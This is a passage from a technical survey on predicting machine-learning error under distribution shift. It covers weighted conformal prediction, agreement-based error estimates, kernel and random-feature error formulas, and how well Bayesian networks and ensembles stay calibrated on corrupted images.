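Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The common "split" version uses a trained model and a separate calibration sample of labelled examples. Each calibration example gets a score that is high when the model predicts the true label poorly, such as 1 minus the probability the model gave that label. With 999 calibration examples and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 900th smallest score. For a new input, the prediction set contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

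If the new example comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 90% chance of being among the first 900. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or misspecified.

Covariate shift breaks the argument because the new example is no longer equally likely to take each place. Tibshirani and colleagues restore it by weighting each calibration score by w(x). The threshold becomes the smallest t for which the calibration scores up to t hold at least 90% of the total weight. This total includes the new input's weight. They tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with five features. Ordinary intervals with a 90% target covered 90.2% of cases without shift but only 82.2% with it. Weighting brought coverage back to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. The test was favourable because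 there were few features and one of the two methods for estimating the weights could represent the shift exactly.

The guarantee is an average over calibration samples and new inputs, so coverage can still be below 90% for a particular kind of input, as *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) notes for the weighted method. It can also be below 90% for a particular calibration sample. Even without shift, this happens for about half of all large samples, according to Pournaderi. The remedy is to aim for slightly higher coverage. For 95% coverage with 95% confidence and weights of at most 4, Pournaderi's simplest bound requires at least 9,600 calibration examples before prediction sets can exclude any labels. A sharper bound requires 1,100.

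The user chooses the coverage in advance, so valid coverage does not estimate accuracy. With ten labels, a set of nine chosen at random reaches 90% coverage, and so does a set containing only the top prediction of a model that is right 90% of the time. Prediction sets can also become useless while the coverage guarantee still holds. In the example with 100 features, a typical target input has a weight of about 90. The weights of 500 calibration examples add up to about 500, so that input holds more than 10% of the total weight and its prediction set contains every label.

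Meghrazi and Li's method connects coverage to accuracy by fixing the size of the prediction set and estimating how often the set misses the right label. For sets of one label, the miss rate is the model's error rate. Their sharpest estimate of the miss rate is normally the importance-weighted error, so it has the same problems with variance and estimated weights as importance weighting.

Estimated weights also weaken the coverage guarantee. On the difficult beans, the weighted method missed the right label up to 16 percentage points more often than it should have. On corrupted photographs, it reached its target coverage in only 5 of 21 settings, even after Meghrazi and Li had excluded the most extreme corruptions. Wang and Goel prove a guarantee for learned weights by capping them and raising the coverage target to make up for the lost weight. In the example with 100 features, a cap of 100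 would require raising the target by 37 percentage points, so this approach could guarantee at most 63% coverage.

Other methods assume only that the target lies within a chosen distance of the source, and protect against the worst shift within that distance. The user must justify the distance. *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea directly to risk. It states that under covariate shift, the target risk is at most the source risk plus the product of the distance between the input distributions and the sensitivity of the model's loss to its input. But the proof does not account for label frequencies also varying with the input. A classifier that always predicts 0 has zero sensitivity, yet its error rises if the target has more inputs with label 1. A correct bound would also need a limit on how quickly the label frequencies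 vary, which unlabelled data cannot supply.

### Error rates from agreement

Another approach uses no source data at all. Donmez, Lebanon and Balasubramanian (2010), in *Unsupervised Supervised Learning I*, assume that we know how common each label is in the target, as we might for a well-studied disease. With two labels and a classifier that is equally accurate on both, the accuracy is

(p − m)/(2p − 1),

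where p is the known frequency of label 1 and m is the share of inputs on which the classifier predicts label 2. If p = 0.75 and m = 0.35, the accuracy is 80%. If we wrongly believed that p was 0.70, we would get 87.5%. The formula fails completely when the labels are equally common, because then the classifier makes the same share of each prediction whatever its accuracy.

Three classifiers can reveal their error rates even if we do not know the label frequencies, provided that their errors are independent once we fix the true label. Suppose again that there are two labels and that each classifier is equally accurate on both. Classifiers 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

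A₁₂ = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂),

where a₁ and a₂ are their accuracies. If we write cᵢ = 2aᵢ − 1, this becomes 2A₁₂ − 1 = c₁c₂. Two classifiers give one equation with two unknowns, but three give three equations with three unknowns, and

c₁² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1)/(2A₂₃ − 1).

If the agreement rates are 74%, 66% and 62%, then c₁² = 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64. The first classifier's accuracy is therefore 90%, and the same method gives 80% and 70% for the others. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates, so we also have to assume that the classifiers are better than chance.

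In *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, Steinhardt and Liang (2016) extend this idea to any number of labels, unequal accuracies and losses based on probabilities. They split each input into three "views" that are independent given the label, and require the model to add up a separate contribution from each. They then average the contributions, and their products in pairs and threes, over unlabelled inputs. These averages determine how common each label is and how strongly each view supports each answer, up to a relabelling of the classes. The target can look completely different from the source, and the number of examples needed depends on the number of labels but not on the number of input features.

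Steinhardt and Liang tested the method on handwritten digits altered to make the assumption of independent views true. For each image, they picked a digit, drew three pictures of it at random and took every third pixel from each. They then dimmed parts of the images to create a shift, and the method estimated the risk accurately even when the distortion was severe. The experiment confirms the mathematics, but it doesn't show that natural images have independent views. In an ordinary picture of a 4, all the pixels come from one person's way of writing it, so different parts of the picture are related even once we know the digit.

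Views learned by a single network rarely meet the condition, because they pass through shared layers and come from the same training data. A blurred image is likely to cause errors in all of them. Suppose three classifiers all fail together on 10% of inputs, and each errs independently on 10% of the rest. Each has an error rate of 19%, but any two agree on 83.8% of inputs, so the formula gives an error rate of only 8.9%, because shared errors raise agreement just as correct answers do.

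Evidence on how much this matters in practice is mixed. Donmez and colleagues found that assuming independence was often adequate on their real data. They also suggest a more general model for correlated errors, which has more parameters to estimate. By contrast, *Seed Word Selection for Weakly-Supervised Text Classification with Unsupervised Error Estimation* (2021) claims that real datasets and classifiers violate most of the assumptions in this area. Steinhardt and Liang call the three-view assumption the most restrictive part of their framework and leave open whether risk can still be estimated when the views are partly dependent.

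### How far can the assumptions be tested?

Amodei and colleagues argue that label shift and conditional independence are typically more testable than covariate shift, because they also restrict what we should see in unlabelled data. For covariate shift, we can only check whether the source covers the target well enough for weighting to work. If a second classifier can separate source from target data almost perfectly, that suggests the coverage is inadequate.

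For label shift, Lipton and colleagues propose reweighting the source examples by the estimated label ratios and comparing the reweighted inputs with the target inputs. A difference too large to be due to chance is evidence against label shift, but a match is weaker evidence for it. In the example with a and b, the reweighted source contains exactly 60% a's, like the target, even if the true shift is a covariate shift. The check can detect that label shift is the wrong assumption only if the inputs can vary in ways that changes in the label frequencies could not explain.

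A fourth classifier makes it possible to test the independence assumption. Three classifiers that each choose between two labels can produce eight patterns of answers, whose frequencies provide seven independent numbers. If each classifier's accuracy can differ between the labels, the independence model also has seven unknowns, so a perfect fit is little evidence for it. Four classifiers provide 15 numbers for nine unknowns, so shared errors will often cause a poor fit.

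Even when many classifiers give a perfect fit, they may be detecting the wrong thing. Suppose several classifiers are meant to recognise cows but respond to grass, and their mistakes about the grass are independent. Their answers will pass the test, but the estimated error rates will be for recognising grass. If the target data contains cows on beaches, the classifiers can agree almost every time and still be wrong about most of the cows.

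## What can be calculated exactly for kernel methods?

The methods for known types of shift start from an already trained model. For kernel regression, we can calculate the average target error before training, using the source and target input distributions, the number of training examples and the true relation between inputs and labels. Since the true relation is usually unknown, these formulas are more useful for explaining why some shifts are worse than others than for predicting a real model's error.

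A kernel K(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are. The Gaussian kernel, for example, is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Kernel regression predicts the label of a new input x as

c₁·K(x, x₁) + c₂·K(x, x₂) + … + cₙ·K(x, xₙ),

where x₁ to xₙ are the training inputs. Training chooses the weights c that minimise the sum of squared errors plus r times a penalty on rough functions. With a Gaussian kernel, such sums can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, and if r is close to 0 they can fit random labels, so the family is highly expressive. It is also open to analysis, because the best weights solve a single set of linear equations, (K + rI)c = y, where K is the matrix of similarities between training inputs and y lists their labels. Deep networks have no comparable formula for their trained weights.

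### A linear example

Suppose the true function is linear in two independent inputs with mean zero, and a trained model's coefficients are too high by 0.1 and 0.5. The expected squared error is the sum of the squared coefficient errors, each multiplied by the variance of its input. If the source variances are 1 and 0.04, the source error is 0.01 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.02. If the target variances are both 1, the target error is 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26.

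The second coefficient was badly wrong from the start, but this added little to the source error because the second input hardly varied there. The target error also depends on how the two inputs are correlated. It is (0.1 + 0.5)² = 0.36 if they always rise together, and (0.5 − 0.1)² = 0.16 if one always falls as the other rises.

### The formula for the target error

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2021) extends this calculation to any kernel. It replaces the separate inputs of the linear example with the kernel's eigenfunctions φ₁, φ₂ and so on. Averaged over the source distribution, the square of each eigenfunction is 1 and the product of any two different eigenfunctions is 0. The kernel is K(x, x′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ·φᵢ(x)·φᵢ(x′), where ηᵢ is the eigenvalue of φᵢ. The regression needs fewer examples to learn eigenfunctions with larger eigenvalues.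 The true function is Σᵢ aᵢ·φᵢ(x), and its labels have noise with variance ε².

After n training examples, the part of coefficient aᵢ that the average fitted model has still not learned is

bᵢ = κ·aᵢ/(n·ηᵢ + κ).

Here κ is an effective penalty. It solves κ = r + Σᵢ κ·ηᵢ/(n·ηᵢ + κ), so it is larger than the r that the user chose, because a limited sample also smooths the fitted function. The expected squared distance between the model and the true function on the target is then, after some rearrangement,

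E = Σᵢⱼ bᵢ·Oᵢⱼ·bⱼ + (Σᵢ bᵢ² + ε²)·γ′/(1 − γ).

The shift affects the formula only through the overlaps Oᵢⱼ, the average of φᵢ(x)·φⱼ(x) over target inputs. Without a shift, Oᵢⱼ is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise. In the linear example, the first eigenfunction is the first input, and the second is the second input divided by 0.2, its standard deviation on the source. The unlearned parts are 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and O₂₂ is 1/0.04 = 25. The first term of the formula gives 0.01 + 25 × 0.01 = 0.26, as before.

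The second term is the variance, which arises because different training sets produce different models. The quantity γ is the sum of n·ηᵢ²/(n·ηᵢ + κ)² over all eigenfunctions, and γ′ is the same sum with each term multiplied by Oᵢᵢ. A shift towards poorly learned eigenfunctions therefore also increases the effect of label noise.

For example, with a linear kernel on the same two inputs, true coefficients of 1, no label noise, n = 25 and r = 0.94, κ is about 1, and the model learns 96% of the first coefficient but only half of the second. The average error is about 0.012 on the source and 0.25 on the target. With 2,500 examples, the target error falls to about 0.0001. More source data can overcome this shift because the second input varies a little on the source. If it did not vary at all, the model would never learn its coefficient, and the target error would stay high however large the sample.

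Canatar and colleagues tested the formula on 1,000 images of handwritten 8s and 9s. They used it to search for target distributions over these images that would minimize or maximize the error, then measured the error in 35 random trials. The measurements closely followed the predicted curves for both kernel regression and neural networks with 2,000 units in each hidden layer. Some shifts lowered the error by giving more weight to images on which the model did well. However, the formula took the labels of all 1,000 images as input, so the experiment confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that the error can be predicted without target labels.

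The derivation used the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous. *Learning between the peaks* (2026) reports that three papers in 2024 proved error formulas for this family of methods under specific assumptions. Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples*, used random matrix theory to derive a matching formula for linear regression under covariate shift. Their version also allows the training examples to be correlated, as in a time series.

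### What makes one shift harder than another

For ordinary linear regression with d inputs, n examples and noise variance σ², the expected target error is

σ²·d/(n − d − 1)·(average of tᵢ/sᵢ),

where sᵢ and tᵢ are the source and target variances in direction i. In the linear example the average ratio is (1 + 25)/2 = 13, so the target error is 13 times the source error. This average is the linear case of the trace in Ge and colleagues' result for well-specified models. It can also fall below 1. *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2025) describes "free-lunch" shifts, in which source inputs that vary more widely than the target inputs make the error lower than if the two distributions were the same.

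In *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021) extend the linear regression formula to a simple neural network whose first layer has fixed random weights, so training adjusts only the output layer. They assume normally distributed inputs and a linear true function, and let the numbers of input variables, examples and random features grow in proportion. In this limit, the model can learn only the linear part of any true function, even though its features are nonlinear. Adding features in the same proportion therefore does not make the model well-specified for a curved relationship.

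They call shift A harder than shift B if A's total target variance is at least as large as B's, and the ratio of A's target variance to B's never increases as we move to directions with more source variance. When total variance is the same on the source and both targets, and label noise is low enough, the harder shift always gives the higher error. Many pairs of shifts cannot be ranked this way, because each puts more variance than the other in some poorly covered directions. Which of the two gives the higher error can then depend on the number of features or the activation function.

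The effect of overparameterization follows from how the number of features enters their formula. Let k be the number of random features per training example, with k above 1 and the penalty r close to 0. The two errors then have the form

source error = A + C/(k − 1) and target error = A′ + C′/(k − 1),

where A, C, A′ and C′ do not depend on k. Both errors fall as k grows, and for a hard shift C′ is at least as large as C, so the gap between them shrinks as well. But the target error never falls below A′. Extra features remove the variation that comes from drawing the features at random, while the error from directions that the source data barely cover remains.

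Eliminating k from the two equations gives a straight line relating target error to source error, with slope C′/C. For example, if A = C = 0.1, A′ = 0.2 and C′ = 0.3, a model with k = 2 has a source error of 0.20 and a target error of 0.50, and one with k = 11 has errors of 0.11 and 0.23. Target error therefore falls by three points for each point that source error falls. The slope is at least 1 for hard shifts and at most 1 for easy ones. In this model it depends only on the inputs and the activation function, so unlabelled data would be enough to calculate it. The intercept also depends on the label noise. The relationship is only approximately linear when r is larger, and the line disappears when there are fewer features than examples. Researchers had already seen similar lines among trained image classifiers, which the theorem does not cover.

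### Worst-case rates

Exact formulas describe the average result for one true function, whereas minimax theory concerns the smallest error that any method can guarantee for every true function in a family. In *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022) show how this error scales for kernels when no input is more than B times as common in the target as in the source. If the kernel has D nonzero eigenvalues, the best guaranteed error is proportional to σ²·B·D/n, so a shift with B = 10 raises it as much as losing nine tenths of the training data. For kernels with infinitely many eigenvalues, the error falls more slowly with n but still depends on B and n only through the ratio B/n.

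Ordinary kernel regression reaches these rates, up to a logarithmic factor, without reweighting examples. The user only has to know B and choose a smaller penalty r when B is larger. A superficially similar method, which minimises the training error among functions no rougher than the true one, works well without a shift but can fail badly with one. Ma and colleagues construct problems where B grows as n^(2/3) and this method's error never falls below a fixed value, while the error of kernel regression with a penalty shrinks towards zero.

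If the density ratio has no upper limit, the average squared weight replaces B, and the method has to weight the source examples and cap the largest weights. In the earlier example with 100 slightly shifted features, 10,000 examples would again be worth about one. Feng, He and colleagues (2023) extended the analysis to other losses, including those used for classification, in *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift*. They found the same division, in which the unweighted method is optimal when the ratio is bounded but not when only the average squared weight is bounded.

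*A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (Zamolodtchikov, 2026) measures the shift differently, by averaging p(x)^(−γ) over target inputs, where p is the source density and γ is a positive exponent. The average is large when many target inputs lie where source examples are rare. It stays meaningful when inputs have no upper limit, where some earlier measures become infinite. The theory uses a nearest-neighbour method and assumes that the true function is smooth to a known degree. It also requires that the input densities be bounded and that the share of inputs close to any point be roughly proportional to the density there, which rules out bell curves. If the true function's slope is limited and there are ten features, halving the guaranteed error takes about 64 times as much data, even under a benign shift.

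These rates describe how the error changes with the amount of data, but give little indication of how large the error is. Ma and colleagues plot their upper bound for 8,000 examples and a noise variance of 1. For a true function with a roughness norm of 1, the lowest value of the bound is about 0.77 without a shift and 2.2 with B = 5. For comparison, a model that always predicted zero would have an error of at most 1.

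### What the formulas need in practice

We can estimate the overlaps Oᵢⱼ from unlabelled data. The true coefficients are harder to estimate, because we cannot tell from the source error which of them the model has got wrong. For example, a second linear model with coefficient errors of 0.141 and 0 also has a source error of 0.02, but its target error is 0.02, while the first model's is 0.26.

Without a shift, we can avoid this problem. Generalized cross-validation, a method from the 1970s, estimates the error on new source data from the training error alone:

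estimated error = training error/(average of r/(r + gᵢ))²,

where the gᵢ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of similarities between training inputs. The average is close to 1 when the model barely adapts to the training labels and close to 0 when it nearly reproduces them. For instance, a training error of 0.02 and an average of 0.2 give an estimate of 0.02/0.04 = 0.5. Atanasov and colleagues show that this works because the training error is proportional to the error on new data, and that the proportionality generally breaks down once the target inputs have different variances or correlations. No single correction factor can then turn the training error into the target error.

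The alternative is to estimate the coefficient errors by regressing the model's mistakes on the inputs in held-out source data. These estimates are least precise for the coefficients that matter most after a hard shift, because the corresponding inputs vary little in the source data. In the linear example, with 1,000 labelled examples and noise variance 1, the standard error would be about 0.03 for the first coefficient and 0.16 for the second. If the second input had a source variance of 0.0001, its coefficient's standard error would be above 3, too large for the estimate to be useful.

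All of this assumes covariate shift. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) also covers cases in which the coefficients change between source and target, but its formula then requires the target coefficients, which source data cannot provide. Exact theory can be hard to use even without this problem. *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation* (2026) derives formulas for training on altered copies of the data and confirms them in simulations, but concludes that practitioners cannot yet use them directly to decide when such copies will help.

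### Wide networks and the neural tangent kernel

Kernel theory applies to a neural network if training hardly changes the network's weights. In that case the output is approximately

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀),

where θ₀ is the list of starting weights and ∇f lists how much the output changes when each weight changes. This is a linear model whose features, the entries of ∇f(x; θ₀), stay fixed during training. The corresponding kernel, K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀), is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018. As layers become infinitely wide, under a suitable scaling of the weights, training by gradient descent on squared error becomes equivalent to kernel regression.

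Widening a network can keep its tangent kernel nearly constant during training. The one-unit network f(x) = u·v·x has the tangent kernel (u² + v²)·x·x′. If both weights start at 0.1 and the correct slope is 1, training raises both weights to 1, and the kernel grows a hundredfold, from 0.02·x·x′ to 2·x·x′. A wider network might sum 10,000 such units, with starting weights of 1 or −1 chosen at random, and divide the sum by 100. Raising its slope by 1 requires each weight to move by only about 0.5%, so the kernel stays almost the same.

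Networks that learn features are closer to the first case. With many inputs, the kernel grows most in the directions that help to predict the source labels, so its eigenfunctions change as well as its scale. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) uses the common terms "lazy" for training that leaves the features nearly fixed and "rich" for training that changes them, and moves networks between the two by rescaling their output. Overlaps calculated before rich training don't describe the trained network. Recalculating them afterward does not fully solve the problem, because the formula is for a kernel that is independent of the training sample, and this kernel has adapted to the sample's labels.

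### Tests on real networks

We can avoid this dependence by using features that a network learned from other data. In *More Than a Toy*, Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022) calculated the tangent kernels of image classifiers already trained on the large ImageNet collection, then used these kernels for regression on new datasets. They compared the results with those from fine-tuning, which lets all the weights change, and from regression on the last layer's features.

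| Dataset and network | Error after fine-tuning | Error with tangent kernel | Error with last layer | Correlation of cross-validation estimate with kernel's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 4.3% | 6.7% | 14.0% | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 15.9% | 19.0% | 33.9% | 0.996 |
| Flowers-102, ResNet-50 | 5.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% | 0.999 |
| Food-101, ResNet-101 | 15.3% | 21.3% | 33.7% | 0.979 |

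The tangent kernel came within 1.4 to 6 percentage points of fine-tuning, so it captures much of what these networks can do. Generalized cross-validation predicted the kernel's squared error well across many sample sizes and penalties, with more than 90% of predictions within 0.09 of the measured value. Estimates based on the size of the fitted weights were negatively correlated with the measured error, with correlations between −0.48 and −0.79.

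These tests involved no shift between the training and test images of each dataset, so a held-out test set would have measured the same error. They still provide evidence that random matrix theory can describe real network features, which a formula for shifted data would also require. They also cast doubt on the common shortcut of assuming that the true coefficients are random and equally large on average in every direction, which Tripuraneni and colleagues use to avoid needing the coefficients themselves. Wei and colleagues tested an estimator built on a similar assumption, and even after they had fitted two constants to the measured errors, its correlation with them ranged from 0.98 down to 0.08. The estimator ignored the alignment between the true function and the kernel's eigenfunctions. Pretraining improved the networks through better alignment, although it also made their eigenvalues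 fall off more slowly, which on its own would have raised the error.

Later theory still assumes fixed features. *Generalization in Representation Models via Random Matrix Theory* (2025) covers a linear output layer on any fixed representation, including the middle layers of a pretrained network. *Optimal Representation Size* (2026) calculates the error when such a layer learns a new task whose inputs have extra variance in one direction. That error is the sum of the squared coefficient errors, plus the extra variance times the squared error along that direction, plus label noise. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025) gives an exact error under shifted inputs for linear attention, a simplified language-model component that infers a linear relation from examples in its prompt. The formula does not need the coefficients of any particular prompt, because the theory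 assumes they are drawn from a known normal distribution for each prompt.

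## Do Bayesian methods know when they will be wrong?

The kernel formulas need the true relation between inputs and labels, which is usually unknown. Bayesian methods replace it with a prior, a probability distribution over the relations that might be true, and can then forecast target error from unlabelled inputs. The forecast is right on average if the prior and the method's other assumptions are right. These assumptions are often wrong for neural networks, and the methods' uncertainty estimates are better for identifying doubtful inputs than for estimating the error rate after a severe shift.

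### What the posterior promises

For a network with weights w and training data D, Bayes' rule gives

p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w)·p(w).

Here p(w) is the prior, and the likelihood p(D | w) is the probability that a network with weights w gives to the training labels. The result, p(w | D), is the posterior. To predict the label of a new input x, we average over all networks in proportion to their posterior probability:

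p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w)·p(w | D) dw.

Networks that fit the training data make similar predictions near those data. Farther away, their predictions can differ, and when they do, the average prediction is less confident. A highly expressive family contains many networks that fit the data, so in principle its average prediction should be less confident wherever data are absent.

The spread of the predictions matters more than the spread of the weights. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026) points out that many different weight settings can represent the same function. *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty* (2026) reports that, in one case with graph networks, the weight posterior roughly doubled in width when the training data grew from 1% to 20% of the full set, while both the error and the predictive uncertainty fell.

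Even a perfect posterior may poorly predict the error rate on one particular target. Suppose two rules fit all the source data, are equally likely under the posterior, and disagree on 40% of target inputs. A model that follows one of them has an expected error rate of 20%, but its actual error rate is 0% if that rule is true and 40% if the other is. The 20% forecast is right on average over many such problems but wrong in each of them. More unlabelled inputs do not help, because the mistakes all depend on which rule is true, and unlabelled inputs do not reveal that.

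According to Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, the standard posterior should be the right one when the prior and likelihood are well specified and inference is exact. To forecast target error, we also need labels to depend on inputs in the same way in the target as in the source (covariate shift), because the likelihood describes that dependence in the source.

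A misspecified model can be very confident and very wrong. In the earlier example, the truth was y = x² and the best straight line on the source was y = x − 1/6. With 10,000 source examples, Bayesian linear regression estimates the line's height at x = 2 as 1.83, with a standard deviation of about 0.004. Including the scatter around the line, which the model treats as noise, raises the standard deviation to 0.075. The actual error is 2.17. The model stays confident this far from the training data because no very different line fits that data as well. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) makes the same point about linear classifiers, which cannot be very uncertain far from their decision boundary, even when the input is unfamiliar.

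### Error bars that ignore the labels

Gaussian processes avoid the problem of approximate inference, because for regression with normally distributed noise we can calculate their posterior exactly. A Gaussian process is a prior over functions in which the values at any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution, with covariances given by a kernel K. Its average prediction is the same as that of kernel regression with the penalty r set to the noise variance. It also gives a variance for each prediction:

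variance at x = K(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ·(K + rI)⁻¹·k(x),

where k(x) lists the similarities between x and the training inputs, and the K inside the brackets is the similarity matrix from kernel regression. If the truth really is a draw from the prior, the average of this variance over target inputs is the expected squared distance between the model and the true function on the target.

For fixed kernel settings, the variance depends only on where the inputs are and not on the training labels, so it stays the same even when the model fits those labels badly.

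After a single noiseless observation at x = 0, a Gaussian process with prior variance 1 and the squared-exponential kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²)) has variance 1 − exp(−1/ℓ²) at x = 1. The length scale ℓ sets how quickly the function can vary. The standard deviation at x = 1 is 0.32 for ℓ = 3 and 0.99 for ℓ = 0.5, whatever the true function is. If the observed label is 1, the process with ℓ = 3 predicts 0.95 at x = 1. The error is 0.05 if the true value there is 1, but 2.95, or about nine standard deviations, if it is −2.

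In practice, people usually choose the length scale by maximising the probability of the training labels, so the labels influence the variance indirectly. In this example they cannot, because a single label is equally probable under every length scale. With more data, the fitted length scale reflects how quickly the function varies on the source, and using it on the target assumes the function varies just as quickly there.

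### Accurate inference made networks less robust

Nobody can calculate a neural network's posterior exactly. Most researchers use approximations that need little computation, so it was long unclear whether poor results came from the approximation or from the Bayesian model itself. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) tried to separate these two explanations with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that would produce exact posterior samples if it ran forever. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the sampling took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data.

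The resulting Bayesian network beat even an ensemble of 50 conventionally trained networks on ordinary test images, but it was the worst of the methods compared on images with added noise, blur and similar corruptions. On heavily pixelated images, its accuracy was 44%, against 69% for a single conventional network that had been about 5 points less accurate on clean images.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) explained why in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. In the standard images of handwritten digits, the pixels near the edges are always black, with value 0. The network multiplies each pixel by a weight, so the weight of an always-black pixel never affects a prediction on the training data. The likelihood is therefore the same for every value of that weight, and the weight's posterior stays equal to its prior no matter how many more images of the same kind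 are collected.

If noise gives those pixels non-zero values, each posterior sample multiplies them by random weights. When there are 100 such pixels, the noise has a standard deviation of 3 and each weight has a prior variance of 1/100, this adds a random term with a standard deviation of about 3 to the input of every first-layer unit. Conventional training penalizes large weights, which pushes the unused ones towards zero, so the network ignores the noise.

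Averaging over many samples removes the random term in a linear model, where positive and negative weights cancel, but not in a neural network. A typical network unit outputs max(0, z), where z is its total input. If z would be 0 without the random term, and that term has a standard deviation of 3, the unit's average output rises from 0 to about 1.2, and later layers receive inputs that never occurred in training.

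The argument covers every direction in which the training inputs do not vary, such as the difference between two pixels that always have the same value. For convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, the relevant directions are those in small image patches. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tested this by adding noise to the digits only along the 50 directions with the least variation. The conventional network was very robust to this noise, but the Bayesian one was not. The two were similarly robust to noise along the 50 directions with the most variation.

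They also compared three ways of training the same fully connected network on digits. Mean-field variational inference is an approximation that takes little compute and gives each weight an independent normal distribution.

| Training method | Clean digits | Gaussian noise | Changed brightness | Added stripe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network with penalty | 98.5% | 70.6% | 50.6% | 34.1% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 97.9% | 62.5% | 68.9% | 47.7% |
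| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 98.2% | 43.2% | 22.3% | 34.8% |

The inference method that most closely approximated the posterior had the lowest accuracy on noisy and brightened digits. The mean-field approximation did better partly because it cannot represent a posterior that is wide in one combination of weights and narrow in the others.

If a network's confidence falls as much as its accuracy, its confidence still predicts how accurate it will be. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the Bayesian networks were on average better calibrated than single networks, so their wider spread gave some warning. But they were much worse calibrated than ensembles when the corruption was strong, and worse than even a single network on the most heavily pixelated images.

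### Priors that repair part of the damage

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues proposed EmpCov, a prior that uses the empirical covariance of the training inputs to give first-layer weights little variance in directions where those inputs vary little. For a convolutional network on digits, EmpCov raised accuracy from 32.7% to 58.3% under Gaussian noise, and from 90.7% to 96.5% under impulse noise, which turns random pixels black or white. In their other experiments, it brought Bayesian networks roughly level with ensembles, especially when the target was a different collection of images.

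It did little for fog and brightness, which shift the average pixel value. If every pixel rises by c, a filter's output changes by c times the sum of the filter's weights. Another prior, SumFilter, keeps this sum close to zero. It greatly improved accuracy under fog and brightness but did not help with Gaussian noise.

Neither prior solves the problem in general. With EmpCov, the Bayesian network still did worse than a single network on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast. EmpCov also failed to help with spurious correlations. When ten added pixels revealed the label during training but not afterwards, a fully connected network scored 87.0% with EmpCov and 90.8% with the ordinary prior. Those ten pixels varied a great deal in training, so EmpCov allowed large weights on them.

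Heavier-tailed priors, which allow occasional large weights, did not solve the problem either. *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (2026) also notes this in its review of this work.

### From the bootstrap to deep ensembles

The bootstrap that Amodei and colleagues suggested leaves each network with only about 63% of the distinct training examples. Deep ensembles instead train every network on the full training set, vary only the random starting weights, and average the networks' predicted probabilities.

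Averaging over an ensemble of networks resembles averaging over a posterior, although researchers first saw ensembles as a rival to Bayesian methods. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues found that ensembles matched the predictions of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo more closely than standard variational inference did.

Both the bootstrap and ensembles can miss uncertainty that is not visible in the data. A pixel that is black in every training image is black in every resampled dataset, and the penalty pushes its weight towards zero in every network. All the networks then ignore it, which protects them from noise in that pixel. But if the pixel mattered on the target distribution, they would all make the same mistake, and so would not disagree.

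*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared these methods under increasingly strong shifts. The study applied 16 kinds of corruption at five intensities to CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet, and measured the expected calibration error. This error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by group size.

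A model's average confidence on unlabelled target inputs can be used to predict its accuracy on them. This prediction is off by at most the calibration error, which adds up the sizes of the gaps between confidence and accuracy in different groups of inputs. The prediction can be closer than that because overconfidence in one group can cancel underconfidence in another. The table gives calibration errors in percentage points, with the median and upper quartile taken across corruptions.

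| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

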